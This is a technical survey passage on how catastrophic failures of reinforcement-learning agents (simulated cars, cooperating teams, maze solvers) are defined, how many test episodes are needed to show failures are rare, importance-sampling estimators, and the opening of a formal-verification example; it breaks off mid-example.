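# Catastrophic failures in autonomous agents: car crashes, conflicts between cooperating agents, and mazes never solved

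## What counts as a catastrophic failure

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. Programmers can write its rules of behaviour by hand or let it learn by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever scored well. These agents drive simulated cars, control robots and play video games, often very well on average, but some fail completely in rare situations. A catastrophic failure is an outcome that the people assessing an agent have declared in advance to be so bad that a single occurrence matters, however well the agent performs on average. Research groups differ widely in who decides which outcomes are catastrophic and what rule they use.

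### A car on a highway

*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) illustrates most of the terms with the example of a car driving on a highway. At every time step, the car receives a camera image, its observation, and then turns left, turns right, goes straight or does nothing. The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy, usually a neural network. The reward is positive for each time step above 60 miles per hour and negative for each one below. Each run from start to end is an episode, which lasts ten seconds, or less if the car hits something. The remaining term, initial condition, means whatever the tester can set before the episode begins, such as the positions of the other cars or the shape of the road.

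Zolfagharian and colleagues distinguish two kinds of fault. An episode has a *functional fault* if it contains a state that breaks a stated requirement, such as a collision. It has a *reward fault* if its total reward is below a set level. In a ten-second driving episode, a car that stays at 25 miles per hour has only a reward fault. If it instead drives at 70 for nine seconds and then hits a truck, it has a functional fault, even though it has collected nine tenths of the available reward. The reward can even favour unsafe behaviour, since a car that ignores stop signs arrives sooner. This is the basic reason to judge failures by a separate rule rather than by total reward.

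Most of the catastrophic failures in this report are of three kinds. In the first, a car on a simulated track hits the wall. In the second, agents on a team obstruct each other, so the team fails even though each member could have done its own part. In the third, an agent searching a maze never reaches its goal. The agents in the second case have exactly the same objective, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes from having objectives that only partly overlap or are completely opposed.

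### The failure indicator

At the AI company DeepMind, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, put the rule in its simplest form. The tester chooses an initial condition *x*, runs one episode, and gets

*C* = *c*(*x*, *Z*)

Here *C* is either 0 or 1, and *C* = 1 marks a catastrophic failure. *Z* stands for all the randomness that the tester neither controls nor observes, in the agent as well as in its surroundings. The function *c* is the failure indicator, the yes-or-no rule itself. Because of *Z*, the same track can end in a crash today and a clean run tomorrow, so each initial condition has its own chance of failure, *f*(*x*) = P(*c*(*x*, *Z*) = 1). If *X* is an initial condition drawn at random from the conditions of use, the failure probability of the agent is the average

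*p* = E[*c*(*X*, *Z*)]

This average doesn't show whether failures are spread across all tracks or concentrated on a few. An agent that crashes once in 10,000 attempts on every track has *p* = 0.0001, and so does an agent that drives 9,999 of 10,000 tracks perfectly but crashes every time on the remaining one. Someone repairing the second agent has one track to find, whereas the first agent has no such track.

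The definition does not specify *c*. For their driving task, which runs in the racing simulator TORCS, Uesato and colleagues counted any collision with a wall as a failure. *C* is the same whether the car brushes the wall at walking pace or hits it head-on. Twelve numbers describe the bends of each track, and the agent earns reward for speed along the middle of the road. In their other task, a simulated human body has to stay on its feet, and it fails if its head drops below 0.7 metres. A crouch to 0.69 metres counts as a fall because the episode ends at that point.

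The starting poses came from 100,000 runs of a separately trained agent, excluding the first ten seconds of each run and every run that ended in a fall. That agent stayed up from each of these poses, so a fall reflects a failure by the agent under test rather than an impossible start.

Calling a wall collision "catastrophic" is a judgement about how bad its consequences are. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company that decides one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. For that company, whether the car crashes matters more than anything else about its performance. But it can't be the only measure, because a car that never leaves the starting line has a failure probability of zero. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) make a similar complaint that when a training method limits mistakes strictly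 enough, an agent can satisfy the limit by not moving.

### When the mistake comes long before the crash

A programmer can define a wall collision in a line of code, but many outcomes are harder to define. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) leaves the decision to a human overseer. An action is catastrophic if the overseer considers it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For example, a car that is still learning may be allowed to drive slowly but not to hit a pedestrian.

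One experiment on three Atari games had to define its own catastrophes. The researchers acknowledge that nothing in these games is really catastrophic, since agents are routinely allowed to die millions of times in research. In Pong, they counted moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen as a catastrophe, although it is harmless in the ordinary game. In Space Invaders, the catastrophe was the agent shooting its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it was dying on the first level.

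Saunders and colleagues also chose these outcomes because they are "locally avoidable", meaning that an overseer with no skill at the game can still avert them at the last moment, for instance by moving the Pong paddle up. When a player is about to lose a point at Pong, often no move can prevent it, because the decisive error happened hundreds of frames earlier. They left such "non-local" catastrophes out of their experiments but noted that driving involves both kinds.

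*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) classifies certain states as catastrophes. It assumes that these states are known and that an optimal agent would visit them rarely or never. Danger states are those from which a catastrophe is fewer than a chosen number of steps away. A second neural network, the "fear model", learns to predict the probability of a catastrophe within that many steps, and the training procedure penalises the agent for entering states where the predicted probability is high. When Lipton and colleagues set the number of steps too low, the method did not seem to help, because the predicted probability rose above zero only in states from which a catastrophe was already inevitable.

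Shperberg and colleagues give the example of a chain of states in which every available action leads one step further along, and the last state is unsafe. The accident happens at the final step, but the mistake is the action that led into the chain. They therefore label state-action pairs as catastrophic, and they concede that it is hard to find the pair that caused an accident. In their experiments, they assume that the agent is given the label. For real vehicles, they point to expert investigators, who already trace the causes of aviation accidents and autonomous car crashes.

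The failure indicator *C* covers a whole episode and equals 1 if the episode ends in failure, whether the agent made the error one step before hitting the wall or a thousand steps before. This makes failures easy to count but doesn't identify which decision caused them.

### Falling below a score

Some tasks contain no event that anyone would call a crash. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran into this with teams of agents. Two of their four test environments have no failure event at all and always run to a fixed length. In the other two the built-in ending had occurred in every episode they recorded, so it could not tell a good test method from a bad one. They turned to the reward instead. An episode fails if its total reward falls below

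*θ* = *μ* − *kσ*

where *μ* is the agent's mean reward over a set of ordinary episodes, *σ* is the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread), and *k* is a severity setting, for which they use 2.

The rule can be used in any environment, since every environment has a reward. But it compares each episode with the agent's own record, so it can miss frequent failures. Suppose an agent scores 100 when it finishes and 0 when it crashes, and it crashes in half its episodes. Its mean and standard deviation are both 50, so the threshold, two standard deviations below the mean, is −50, and no crash counts as a failure. Crashes count only if they happen in fewer than one episode in five. The rule makes sense for an agent whose bad episodes are already unusual, but it would be a poor way to certify an unknown one.

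Gross and colleagues also use a variant that sets the threshold at a low quantile of the agent's own rewards, such as the worst few per cent. This fixes the failure rate in advance, which is fair for comparing search methods but useless for finding out how often the agent fails. They also acknowledge that a low total reward does not show whether the agents interfered with each other, which would be a coordination failure, or whether one of them simply played badly.

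With a suitable reward, defining failure by a threshold and defining it by an event give the same result. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), for example, a robot might receive a reward of 1 only once it has a firm grip on a cup, and the policy fails if the robot doesn't have that grip by the time limit.

The choice of failure criterion matters more in some cases than in others. *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (2023) tests an agent that takes over a simulated body from a different agent mid-run. The paper first counts failures by the simulator's own rule for ending an episode, then lets the agent continue past that point and counts failures by several thresholds on the reward over the next 500 steps. It calls the agent's failure rate unacceptable under every version, and most of the runs that the simulator would have ended had no chance of a high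 score anyway. This gives some indirect support for blunt cut-offs like the 0.7 metres.

*Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) describes agents that defend a computer network, and it counts an episode as catastrophic if the mean alert level exceeds 8. One design had the best average return over its worst tenth of episodes (−5,864, against −6,108 and −6,226 for two rivals), yet it also had the highest rate of catastrophic episodes (3.5 per cent, against 1.0 and 1.5). The rivals' percentages amount to one episode in 100 and three in 200, so the exact ranking is unreliable. Still, the two measures can rank designs differently, because one averages the returns of the worst episodes and the other counts how many episodes exceed the alert threshold.

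### How much harm

None of these rules measures damage. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to measure it in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* by comparing what happens with what would have happened if nobody had deployed the agent. They call the value of that alternative the baseline value, and any performance below it is detrimental. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below the baseline without causing a catastrophe, so they add a second, usually far lower mark. This is the "orthogonal value", the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, which is roughly the value of the world with the benefits of past human activity undone. The degree of catastrophe depends on how far performance has dropped from the baseline towards the orthogonal value. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses a similar scale and sets a safety threshold on it, below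 which performance counts as catastrophic.

On such a scale, a single wrecked car is much closer to the vase than to the far end. Marklund and colleagues also define performance as an expected value, averaged over everything the designer is unsure about, so their definition applies to a way of designing agents rather than to a single episode. One terrible episode in 10,000 may not change that average much, but a failure indicator is meant to flag it.

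Safety engineers use more practical severity scales. *14 C.F.R. § 25.4*, a US rule for large aircraft, classes a failure condition as catastrophic if it would result in multiple fatalities, usually with the loss of the airplane. Serious or fatal injuries to a relatively small number of people other than the flight crew belong one class lower. US defence projects use the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023). The 882E severity table, as it appears in a briefing on the National Defense Industrial Association's website, classes a mishap as catastrophic if it could result in death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental impact or a loss of more than $10 million.

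So a crash that kills one motorist would be catastrophic under the defence table but not under the aviation rule. Scraping a barrier in TORCS would not be catastrophic under either. The engineers also class a hazard by what it *could* lead to, whereas *C* records what happened in one run. They rate severity and likelihood separately, then combine the two ratings to express each risk. Uesato and colleagues give the probability, *p*, in fine detail but use only two levels of severity.

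The word "failure" fits awkwardly here. A US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposal on system safety defines a failure as an occurrence after which a component no longer functions as intended, and treats errors separately, as possible causes of failures. When a learned policy steers into a wall on an unusual bend, no part has broken, and the network computes the same function as it did the day before. An aviation engineer would probably classify the crash as a design error.

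### Does getting lost count?

An obvious objection to the third example is that it seems a stretch to call an unsolved maze catastrophic when the same word describes the loss of an airliner. An agent that wanders through a simulated maze until time runs out kills nobody and breaks nothing. By the standard of Marklund and colleagues, it is not even detrimental, since the world is just as it would have been without the agent. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) documents a recent maze failure, in which an agent in a two-dimensional maze issues its stop command before reaching the goal.

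An unsolved maze counts as a catastrophic failure because it stands in for failures that could hurt people. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes navigation agents that match people on average but still fail completely on some surprisingly simple mazes. A car that drives well everywhere except on one bend fails in the same way, and mazes let researchers study that pattern cheaply and without hurting anyone. Testers also often group unfinished tasks with crashes. In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (2023), the parking agent's failures include both running out of time before the car is properly in its space and hitting the car parked next to it.

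The reply seems sound, but it means that "catastrophic" now describes the rule of the test rather than real damage, as it already did for the paddle in Pong. "Complete failure" would have been a better term for the maze results. A failure rate from a maze doesn't indicate how many people an agent would injure. It can show that rare total failures exist, how they are spread over the initial conditions, and whether a given test method finds them. Severity depends on how the agent is used. The same inability to find a goal would waste a few minutes of a game player's time, but it might lead to the death of a person trapped in a collapsed building.

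### Ordinary conditions and attackers

The failures at issue here happen without an attacker, as when a car meets an awkward bend or two robots each wait for the other to move. Kohli and colleagues call these natural failures and argue that designers must guard against them as well as against adversaries. An adversary can cause a failure by altering the agent's inputs. In Kohli and colleagues' example, an image classifier correctly labels a photograph of a sloth with more than 99 per cent confidence. After they add noise too faint for a person to see, it labels the picture a race car, again with more than 99 per cent confidence. Somebody could do the same to a car's camera feed. The FAA makes a similar distinction in its proposal, where an "event" includes gusts, lightning and bird strikes but not sabotage.

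Adversarial testing is easily confused with an adversarial attack. In random testing, the tester draws initial conditions at random from the conditions of use and counts the failures, while in adversarial testing the tester picks conditions that are likely to make the agent fail. The "adversary" of Uesato and colleagues is the algorithm that picks these conditions. It has less freedom than an attacker because it can only choose a track or a starting pose, can't interfere with the agent afterward, and can't generate inputs outside the distribution on which the agent trained. Gross and colleagues likewise look for states in which unperturbed agents fail to cooperate. The practical reason for the restriction, according to Zolfagharian and colleagues, is that tampering with an agent's inputs tends to produce situations that could not occur, and tests robustness to tampering more than whether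 the agent does its job.

The distinction between the two is only as clear as the description of the conditions of use. Experimenters write a simulator's track generator, so a hairpin bend is an ordinary condition if the generator can produce it. No one has a complete list of ordinary conditions for public roads. Mud on a stop sign is ordinary and a prankster's sticker is an attack, though the camera may record much the same image and the policy may make the same mistake. A tester can measure how often mud appears and include that rate in *p*. But a prankster chooses the sign and the day, so testing the car on a random sample of past conditions won't give a reliable rate for future stickers.

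## How many trials it takes to show that a failure is rare

Suppose an agent drives 10,000 simulated tracks and never hits a wall. Its failure probability *p* could be zero, but it could also be one in 20,000, because an agent that crashes at that rate has a 61 per cent chance of driving 10,000 tracks without a crash. A clean record rules out only the values of *p* that would have made it unlikely, so it takes an enormous number of episodes to show that a failure is very rare.

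### What a clean record shows

If every episode fails with probability *p* and the episodes are independent, the chance of *n* episodes without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, a tester rejects any value of *p* that makes this chance smaller than 5 per cent. The largest value that survives satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p* the left side is very close to exp(−*np*), so *np* = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, and

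*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* episodes without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure probability *p* is about 3/*n*. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The 10,000 clean tracks are therefore consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure probability of up to 0.0003. The probability that *p* is below 0.0003 also depends on how good the agent seemed before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95 per cent.

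The imaginary car company of Uesato and colleagues needs a crash rate below one in 100 million miles, so it has to drive 300 million miles without a crash. Uesato and colleagues put the minimum at 100 million, but a car exactly at the limit has a 37 per cent chance of covering that distance cleanly, which makes it weak evidence. If the car crashes once along the way, the total rises to about 474 million. (In an appendix they also give a chance above 50 per cent of seeing no failure in 2/*p* episodes. Their own formula gives exp(−2), or about 14 per cent, so random testing is a little less hopeless than they suggest.)

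Simulation makes each episode easier to run but doesn't reduce the number needed. In the median case, the agents controlling a simulated human body fell once in 110,000 episodes, so a tester needs about 330,000 random episodes for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one fall. Training the agents took fewer than 300,000 episodes.

Averaging the reward instead of counting crashes doesn't avoid this problem. Machine learning researchers usually trust a test average because of results such as Hoeffding's inequality, which uses the range of possible losses to limit how far a sample average can be from the true one. The number of samples it requires grows with the square of that range. Uesato and colleagues calculate that if a crash counts as much as 100 million ordinary miles, the company needs 10¹⁶ times as many trips as it would if crashes counted no more than ordinary driving. That is too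 pessimistic for a car that rarely crashes, because Hoeffding's inequality doesn't depend on how rare the large loss is. With one crash per 100 million miles, the variance of the loss grows only in proportion to the range, and the multiplier falls to about 10⁸, which is still far too large to be practical.

### The mileage for a real car

*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies this calculation to real accident rates. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. At 50 per cent confidence, which the car industry sometimes accepts for components, the fleet would need about 64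 million miles, or three years.

A test needs the fewest miles when no deaths occur. If deaths do occur, the relative error in the estimated rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of deaths. Estimating the rate to within 20 per cent takes (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, where 1.96 is the usual multiplier for 95 per cent confidence. At the human rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculate how far a car that is 20 per cent safer than human drivers would have to go to prove it. A test of 5 billion miles would detect the difference only half the time, and detecting it 80 per cent of the time would take 11 billion.

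| What the test must show, with 95 per cent confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, after no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20 per cent below the human rate, detected 80 per cent of the time | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

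The number of trials needed depends heavily on which failure the developer cares about. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015, with 11 crashes and no deaths. By the 3/*n* rule, driving that far without a death was compatible with a death rate more than 200 times that of human drivers.

Kalra and Paddock consider even these distances optimistic, because the calculation treats the human rate as fixed and exactly known. That rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and many minor crashes go unrecorded. The calculation also treats deaths as independent, although one crash can kill several people. Fatal crashes are rarer than deaths, so a test for fatal crashes would take even more miles.

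Another objection is that no developer starts from complete ignorance. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system safety mailing list, a researcher points out that nobody would build such a car without first taking many precautions. The researcher considers it more realistic to ask how much safe driving adds to the developer's existing confidence.

Suppose an engineer believes that a new car will kill either one person per billion miles or one per 10 million, and gives the higher rate a 10 per cent chance. After 30 million miles without a death, that chance drops to 0.6 per cent. If the engineer had started at 50 per cent, it would drop to about 5 per cent. The engineer learns a lot from a tenth of the mileage in the imagined company's case, but largely by assuming that the car is either very good or very bad. A car with two deaths per 100 million miles, about twice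 the human rate, would have a 55 per cent chance of driving 30 million miles without a death. The post's author also warns that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the final confidence depends heavily on the starting one.

### Finding a failure and measuring its frequency

If random testing is too slow, the tester can instead look for failures where they are likely. Whether this helps depends on what the tester wants to know. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks for someone who can run a system but can't analyse its insides. The tester chooses a *disturbance trajectory*, meaning everything in the surroundings that can vary over an episode, such as how hard another driver brakes at each moment. Each trajectory has a probability density, which describes how likely it is to occur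 when the system is in use.

- *Failure search*, or falsification, means finding any trajectory that makes the system violate a safety requirement.
- *Most-likely failure analysis* means finding the violating trajectory with the highest probability density.
- *Failure probability estimation* means computing the chance that a trajectory drawn from the conditions of use leads to a violation, which is *p*.

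All three concern requirements that some bad event never happens, because a single recorded episode can prove a violation. Solving a maze requires that a good event, reaching the goal, eventually happens, and no finite episode can prove that the agent would never have reached it. A time limit makes this requirement testable. One example in the survey is a vehicle that must come within 10 feet of its goal in the next 100 seconds.

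The best strategy for finding failures is nearly useless for estimating *p*. Uesato and colleagues note that if a tester knew the failure probability *f*(*x*) of every initial condition, the fastest way to produce a failure would be to run the agent repeatedly on the condition most likely to cause one. Those runs would give no information about any other condition, or about how often that one occurs.

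Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, tested a neural network that detects runways in camera images from a landing aircraft. In 999 runs on deliberately chosen approaches, it missed the runway 571 times (57 per cent). Moss and colleagues estimated its failure probability in ordinary use at 0.58 per cent. Taking the share of failures in these runs as the failure rate would therefore overstate it about 100-fold.

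Knowing the most likely failure is more useful for deciding what to repair first. No car can avoid every possible accident, so Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, prefer looking for likely accidents to looking for any accident. But knowing the most likely failure doesn't give *p* either, because there could be a thousand other kinds of crash, each half as likely, that together contribute 500 times as much risk.

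### Testing hard conditions more often

Importance sampling lets the tester choose hard conditions and then corrects the result for that choice. Let *d*(*x*) be the frequency of condition *x* in ordinary use and *q*(*x*) its frequency in the test. If there is a finite list of conditions, then

*p* = Σ *d*(*x*) *f*(*x*) = Σ *q*(*x*) · [*d*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] · *f*(*x*)

where the sums run over all conditions. (For continuous quantities such as the curvature of a bend, *d* and *q* are densities and integrals replace the sums.) The second expression only multiplies and divides by *q*(*x*), so it has the same value, but it is now an average over conditions drawn from the *test*. The ratio *W* = *d*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) is the importance weight. A road type that makes up one in 1,000 episodes of use and half of the test gets a weight of 0.002.

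The tester doesn't know *f*(*x*), but the outcome *C* of a run on *x* equals *f*(*x*) on average, so the tester can estimate *p* by averaging *W* × *C* over all the runs. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would average out to *p* over many repetitions of the whole test. That holds for any *q* the tester picks, as long as *q*(*x*) is above zero wherever failures can happen in use.

Although every permitted *q* gives the right answer on average, some give much noisier estimates than others. Since *C* is 0 or 1, *C*² = *C*, and the mean square of *W* × *C* is

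*M* = Σ *d*(*x*)² *f*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)

The variance of a single run's contribution is *M* − *p*², so the best *q* is the one with the smallest *M*. Because the values of *q* add up to 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

*M* ≥ (Σ *d*(*x*) √*f*(*x*))²

with equality only when *q*(*x*) is proportional to *d*(*x*) √*f*(*x*). The tester should sample each condition in proportion to its ordinary frequency times the square root of its failure probability.

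The rule includes a square root because the tester can't control the randomness *Z*. Suppose two roads are equally common, and the car crashes in 4 per cent of episodes on one and 1 per cent on the other. The rule is to test the worse road twice as often, which cuts the variance by about a tenth compared with testing both equally. Testing it four times as often, in proportion to the crash rates, gives the same variance as testing both equally. In general, sampling in proportion to *d*(*x*) *f*(*x*), without the root, is no better than random testing whenever every condition has some chance of failure. The tester gets more crashes but too few runs on the safer roads, where each crash has a large weight.

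When the tester controls all the randomness, the agent either always fails or never fails under a given condition. Then *f*(*x*) is 0 or 1 and equals its own square root, so the best test draws only conditions that cause failure, in proportion to how often they occur in use. Every run fails, every weight equals *p*, and the variance is zero. Corso and colleagues use this distribution of failures as their ideal, which fits their setting because the disturbances account for all the randomness. Sampling from it requires already knowing where all the failures are.

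A tester with only a rough guess at *f* can still use the square-root rule. Uesato and colleagues draw a condition at random, accept it with probability equal to the square root of the guess, and run the agent only on accepted conditions. Drawing and rejecting conditions takes almost no compute compared with running an episode. A bad guess makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, as long as the guess is never too close to zero.

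### Two kinds of road

Suppose hard roads make up 0.1 per cent of all roads, and the car crashes in 10 per cent of episodes on them and never on other roads. Then the probability of a crash in an episode is *p* = 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001.

The tester wants a relative standard error of 10 per cent, so that the estimate is typically off by about a tenth of *p*. With random testing, the relative standard error after *n* episodes is √((1 − *p*)/(*np*)), so the tester needs about 1,000,000 episodes, with about 100 crashes. If the tester instead drives only on hard roads, every weight is 0.001, and the estimate is 0.001 times the share of episodes that end in a crash. That share is about 0.1, and estimating it with the same relative standard error takes (1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × 0.1²) = 900 episodes, with about 90 crashes. This reduction of more than a thousandfold comes entirely from knowing which roads are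 hard.

Suppose the car also crashes once in 10,000 episodes on the other roads. These roads make up 99.9 per cent of episodes, so they add 0.999 × 0.0001 to the risk, almost exactly as much as the hard roads, and the true *p* is about 0.0002. The 900 episodes on hard roads still give an estimate of about 0.0001, with a standard error of 10 per cent. The tester has missed half the risk and can't tell from the data, which include no episodes on the other roads.

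The test violates the condition for unbiasedness because *q* is zero on roads where crashes happen. Spending 1 per cent of the episodes on ordinary roads removes the bias, but rarely changes the estimate much. The nine ordinary episodes will almost certainly contain no crash, so the tester still reports about 0.0001, half the true risk. About once in 1,100 such tests, one of the nine does end in a crash. Its weight of nearly 100 raises the estimate to 0.11, more than 500 times the true risk. These rare overestimates bring the average over all such tests to the correct value.

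Sampling by the square-root rule would be safe, but it puts only 3 per cent of the episodes on hard roads and needs about 266,000 episodes in total, compared with 500,000 for random testing. The saving has shrunk from a thousandfold to less than twofold because half the risk now lies in rare crashes on ordinary roads, and the tester cannot tell which ordinary episodes will end in a crash.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method will often underestimate *p* if it underrates some conditions and the number of runs is limited. They could check for this in their own agents because they had also run 5 million random episodes of the driving task and 20 million of the other task, which nobody could do with real cars. They suggest running random testing alongside their method and using its result if it finds at least several failures. Running both takes at most twice as many runs as the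 faster method alone. This wouldn't correct the two-road estimate, though, because 900 random episodes would most likely contain no crash.

### Where real tests depart from the formulas

Both the 3/*n* bound and the standard errors assume independent episodes. The cars in one fleet share their software, and often their city and weather, so one unfamiliar situation can make many of them fail in the same hour. If 3,000 episodes without a failure came in groups of ten that always ended alike, the tester would have only 300 independent results, and the upper bound would be 0.01 rather than 0.001.

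The formulas also assume that the tester knows the conditions of use. In 2016, a member of the same system-safety mailing list read from the RAND graph that a million miles, or only 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each, would be enough to show that a driverless car's crash rate is at least as good as a human's. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, added that this holds only "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as for the human drivers. A developer who tests mainly on sunny suburban roads could give the few rainy miles more weight, but reweighting can't account for snow if the cars have never driven in it.

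With importance sampling, an error in the assumed frequencies causes an error in the estimated failure rate. If hard roads make up 0.3 per cent of all roads rather than the assumed 0.1, they contribute three times as much to the failure rate as estimated, and running more episodes won't reveal the mistake. Simulated traffic raises the same problem. Corso and colleagues had no driving data, so they chose the probabilities for the other cars' behaviour themselves, such as a 1 per cent chance of moderate braking and a 0.1 per cent chance of hard braking per time step. They say real data should determine these numbers.

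Finally, the policy has to stay the same throughout the test. Few developers would leave a car's software untouched for 12.5 years, and it would be risky to assume that every update makes it safer. Uesato and colleagues ran 160,000 episodes on each of 50 versions of one agent, saved at intervals during training, and the later versions were not consistently more reliable. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* mentions later work that extends the Bayesian argument to a changed car or a changed use. Anyone using such an argument has to judge how much of the old evidence still applies after the change.

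### Estimators that learn where failures are

The two-road example assumes that the hard roads are already labelled. In practice, the tester has to learn where the failures are, either during testing or beforehand. Uesato and colleagues learn this beforehand from less-trained versions of the agent.

Bayesian safety validation, the method of Moss and colleagues, uses the results of earlier runs to choose which conditions to test next. After each round it fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the chance of failure at untried conditions and how uncertain each prediction is. It then picks three new conditions: one where the prediction is uncertain, one on the predicted boundary between failure and success, and one inside a predicted failure region. For the runway detector, the conditions were the angle of descent and the distance to the runway. The estimated chance of failure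 settled at 0.58 per cent after just over 400 runs, whereas 999 random runs would have produced only about six failures.

Nobody knows the detector's true failure rate, so the evidence for accuracy comes from three artificial problems with known answers. After 999 runs, the estimates were off by 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1 per cent. Four simpler ways of choosing conditions, used with the same statistical model, were off by 17 to 58 per cent on the first two problems, but the best of them was within 0.3 per cent on the third.

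Moss and colleagues also tested the method with parts of it switched off, using only 90 runs on the second problem, which has two separate failure regions. Sampling only inside predicted failure regions found the most failures, in 71 per cent of runs, but its estimate of *p* was off by 22 per cent. Sampling only where the model was uncertain found failures in just 4 per cent of runs, but its estimate was off by only 4 per cent. All three parts together had a slightly smaller error, 3.6 per cent. This is good evidence that a method can be excellent at finding failures and poor at estimating how likely they are.

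If the same input always gives the same result, the final estimate comes from the model's predictions over a grid of conditions, weighted by how often each occurs. A failure region missing from the model's predictions counts as safe, like the ordinary roads in the example. The runway test also varied only two quantities, and Moss and colleagues emphasise that the exact estimate depends largely on the assumed conditions of use. They still report that the method is supplementing the FAA certification work for an autonomous cargo aircraft.

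For systems with uncontrolled randomness, the method weights the observed outcomes directly and divides by the sum of the weights, which gives an estimate that becomes accurate as the number of runs grows. The test used a simulated agent that must find a lit area to work out where it is and then stop at a target. In one version, failure meant never stopping, much like an agent lost in a maze. This happened in about 0.041 per cent of 100,000 random runs and in about 9 per cent of the runs that the method chose.

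Long episodes cause a different problem. When the tester alters the disturbance at every time step, the episode's weight is the product of the ratios *d*/*q* at all the steps. If the ratios are independent and each has a mean square of 1.05, the mean square of the product is about 130 after 100 steps and about 10²¹ after 1,000. A few episodes with very large weights then determine the whole estimate. Episodes in the TORCS driving task can last 3,600 steps.

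One remedy is to choose each disturbance based on the current state. Corso and colleagues show that the ideal tester multiplies the ordinary probability of each disturbance by *v*(*s*′)/*v*(*s*), where *v*(*s*) is the chance of eventual failure from the current state *s*, and *s*′ is the state the disturbance leads to. In the product of these ratios along an episode, every *v* cancels except the first and last. Every sampled episode then ends in failure and has the same weight, *v* of the starting state, which is the failure probability to be estimated. But the tester needs *v* for every state in advance. Corso and colleagues compute it by working backwards from crashes, which is feasible for two simulated cars with 900 possible states each. For five cars, they combine the solutions for pairs of cars and learn how much weight to give each pair.

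Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, train a neural network to choose the disturbances instead. The network outputs a probability distribution over disturbances for the current state, and training penalises it heavily for leaving out kinds of failure that can occur. In a test where a controller tries to keep a pendulum upright, the network learned to push the pendulum further in the direction it was already leaning. None of 200 random episodes ended in a fall, while the trained network produced falls on both sides. Delecki and colleagues report more accurate estimates than random testing and earlier importance sampling methods on four simulated problems. Their method relies on a graded measure of how close each episode came to failure, so it would have much less to learn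 from if it only had a yes-or-no failure indicator.

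## What can be proved about a learned controller

The 3/*n* bound on the failure probability never reaches zero, however many clean episodes a tester collects. A formal proof can rule out a failure entirely, because it applies to all of the infinitely many inputs in a chosen region. Kohli and colleagues point out that no amount of testing can give such a guarantee. A proof requires the weights of the policy's network, whereas random testing only requires running the policy. Most verifiers (programs that search for such proofs) also examine only a single decision of the policy rather than a whole episode.

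### From a forbidden action to a proof

The tester writes the forbidden behaviour as two conditions. The precondition describes the inputs of interest, such as every sensor reading with an obstacle less than 20 centimetres ahead. The postcondition describes the output that must not occur, such as a decision to drive forward. The verifier then searches for an input that meets the precondition and produces an output that meets the postcondition. Any such input is a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network. If the verifier shows that no such input exists, it has proved that the forbidden behaviour cannot occur for those inputs. It may also run out of time or precision without reaching either result. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how one leading verifier reports these results as "falsified", "verified"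 or "unknown".

To show that no such input exists, the verifier calculates limits on what each layer of the network can output. Take a robot that measures the free distance ahead, *x*₁, and to its left, *x*₂, both in metres and at most 1. Its network has two hidden units and one output:

*h*₁ = max(0, 2*x*₁ + *x*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁)

*y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂ − 1.2

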